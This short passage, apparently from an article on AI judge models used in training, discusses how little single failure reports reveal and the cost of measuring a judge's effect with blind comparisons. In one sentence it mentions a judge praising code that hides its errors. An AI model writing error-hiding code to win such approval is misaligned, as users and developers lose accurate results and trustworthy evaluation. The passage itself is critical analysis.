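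Failure reports are selective too. A single case shows that a judge can praise code that hides its errors, but not how often this happens. Wahi warns against inferring frequencies from the report's eleven kinds of failure, which all came from one model family.

To measure a judge's contribution, a developer would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in the judge used and have people compare them blind. This is expensive at the scale of a leading model, and a company satisfied with its product has little commercial reason to pay for the second version.
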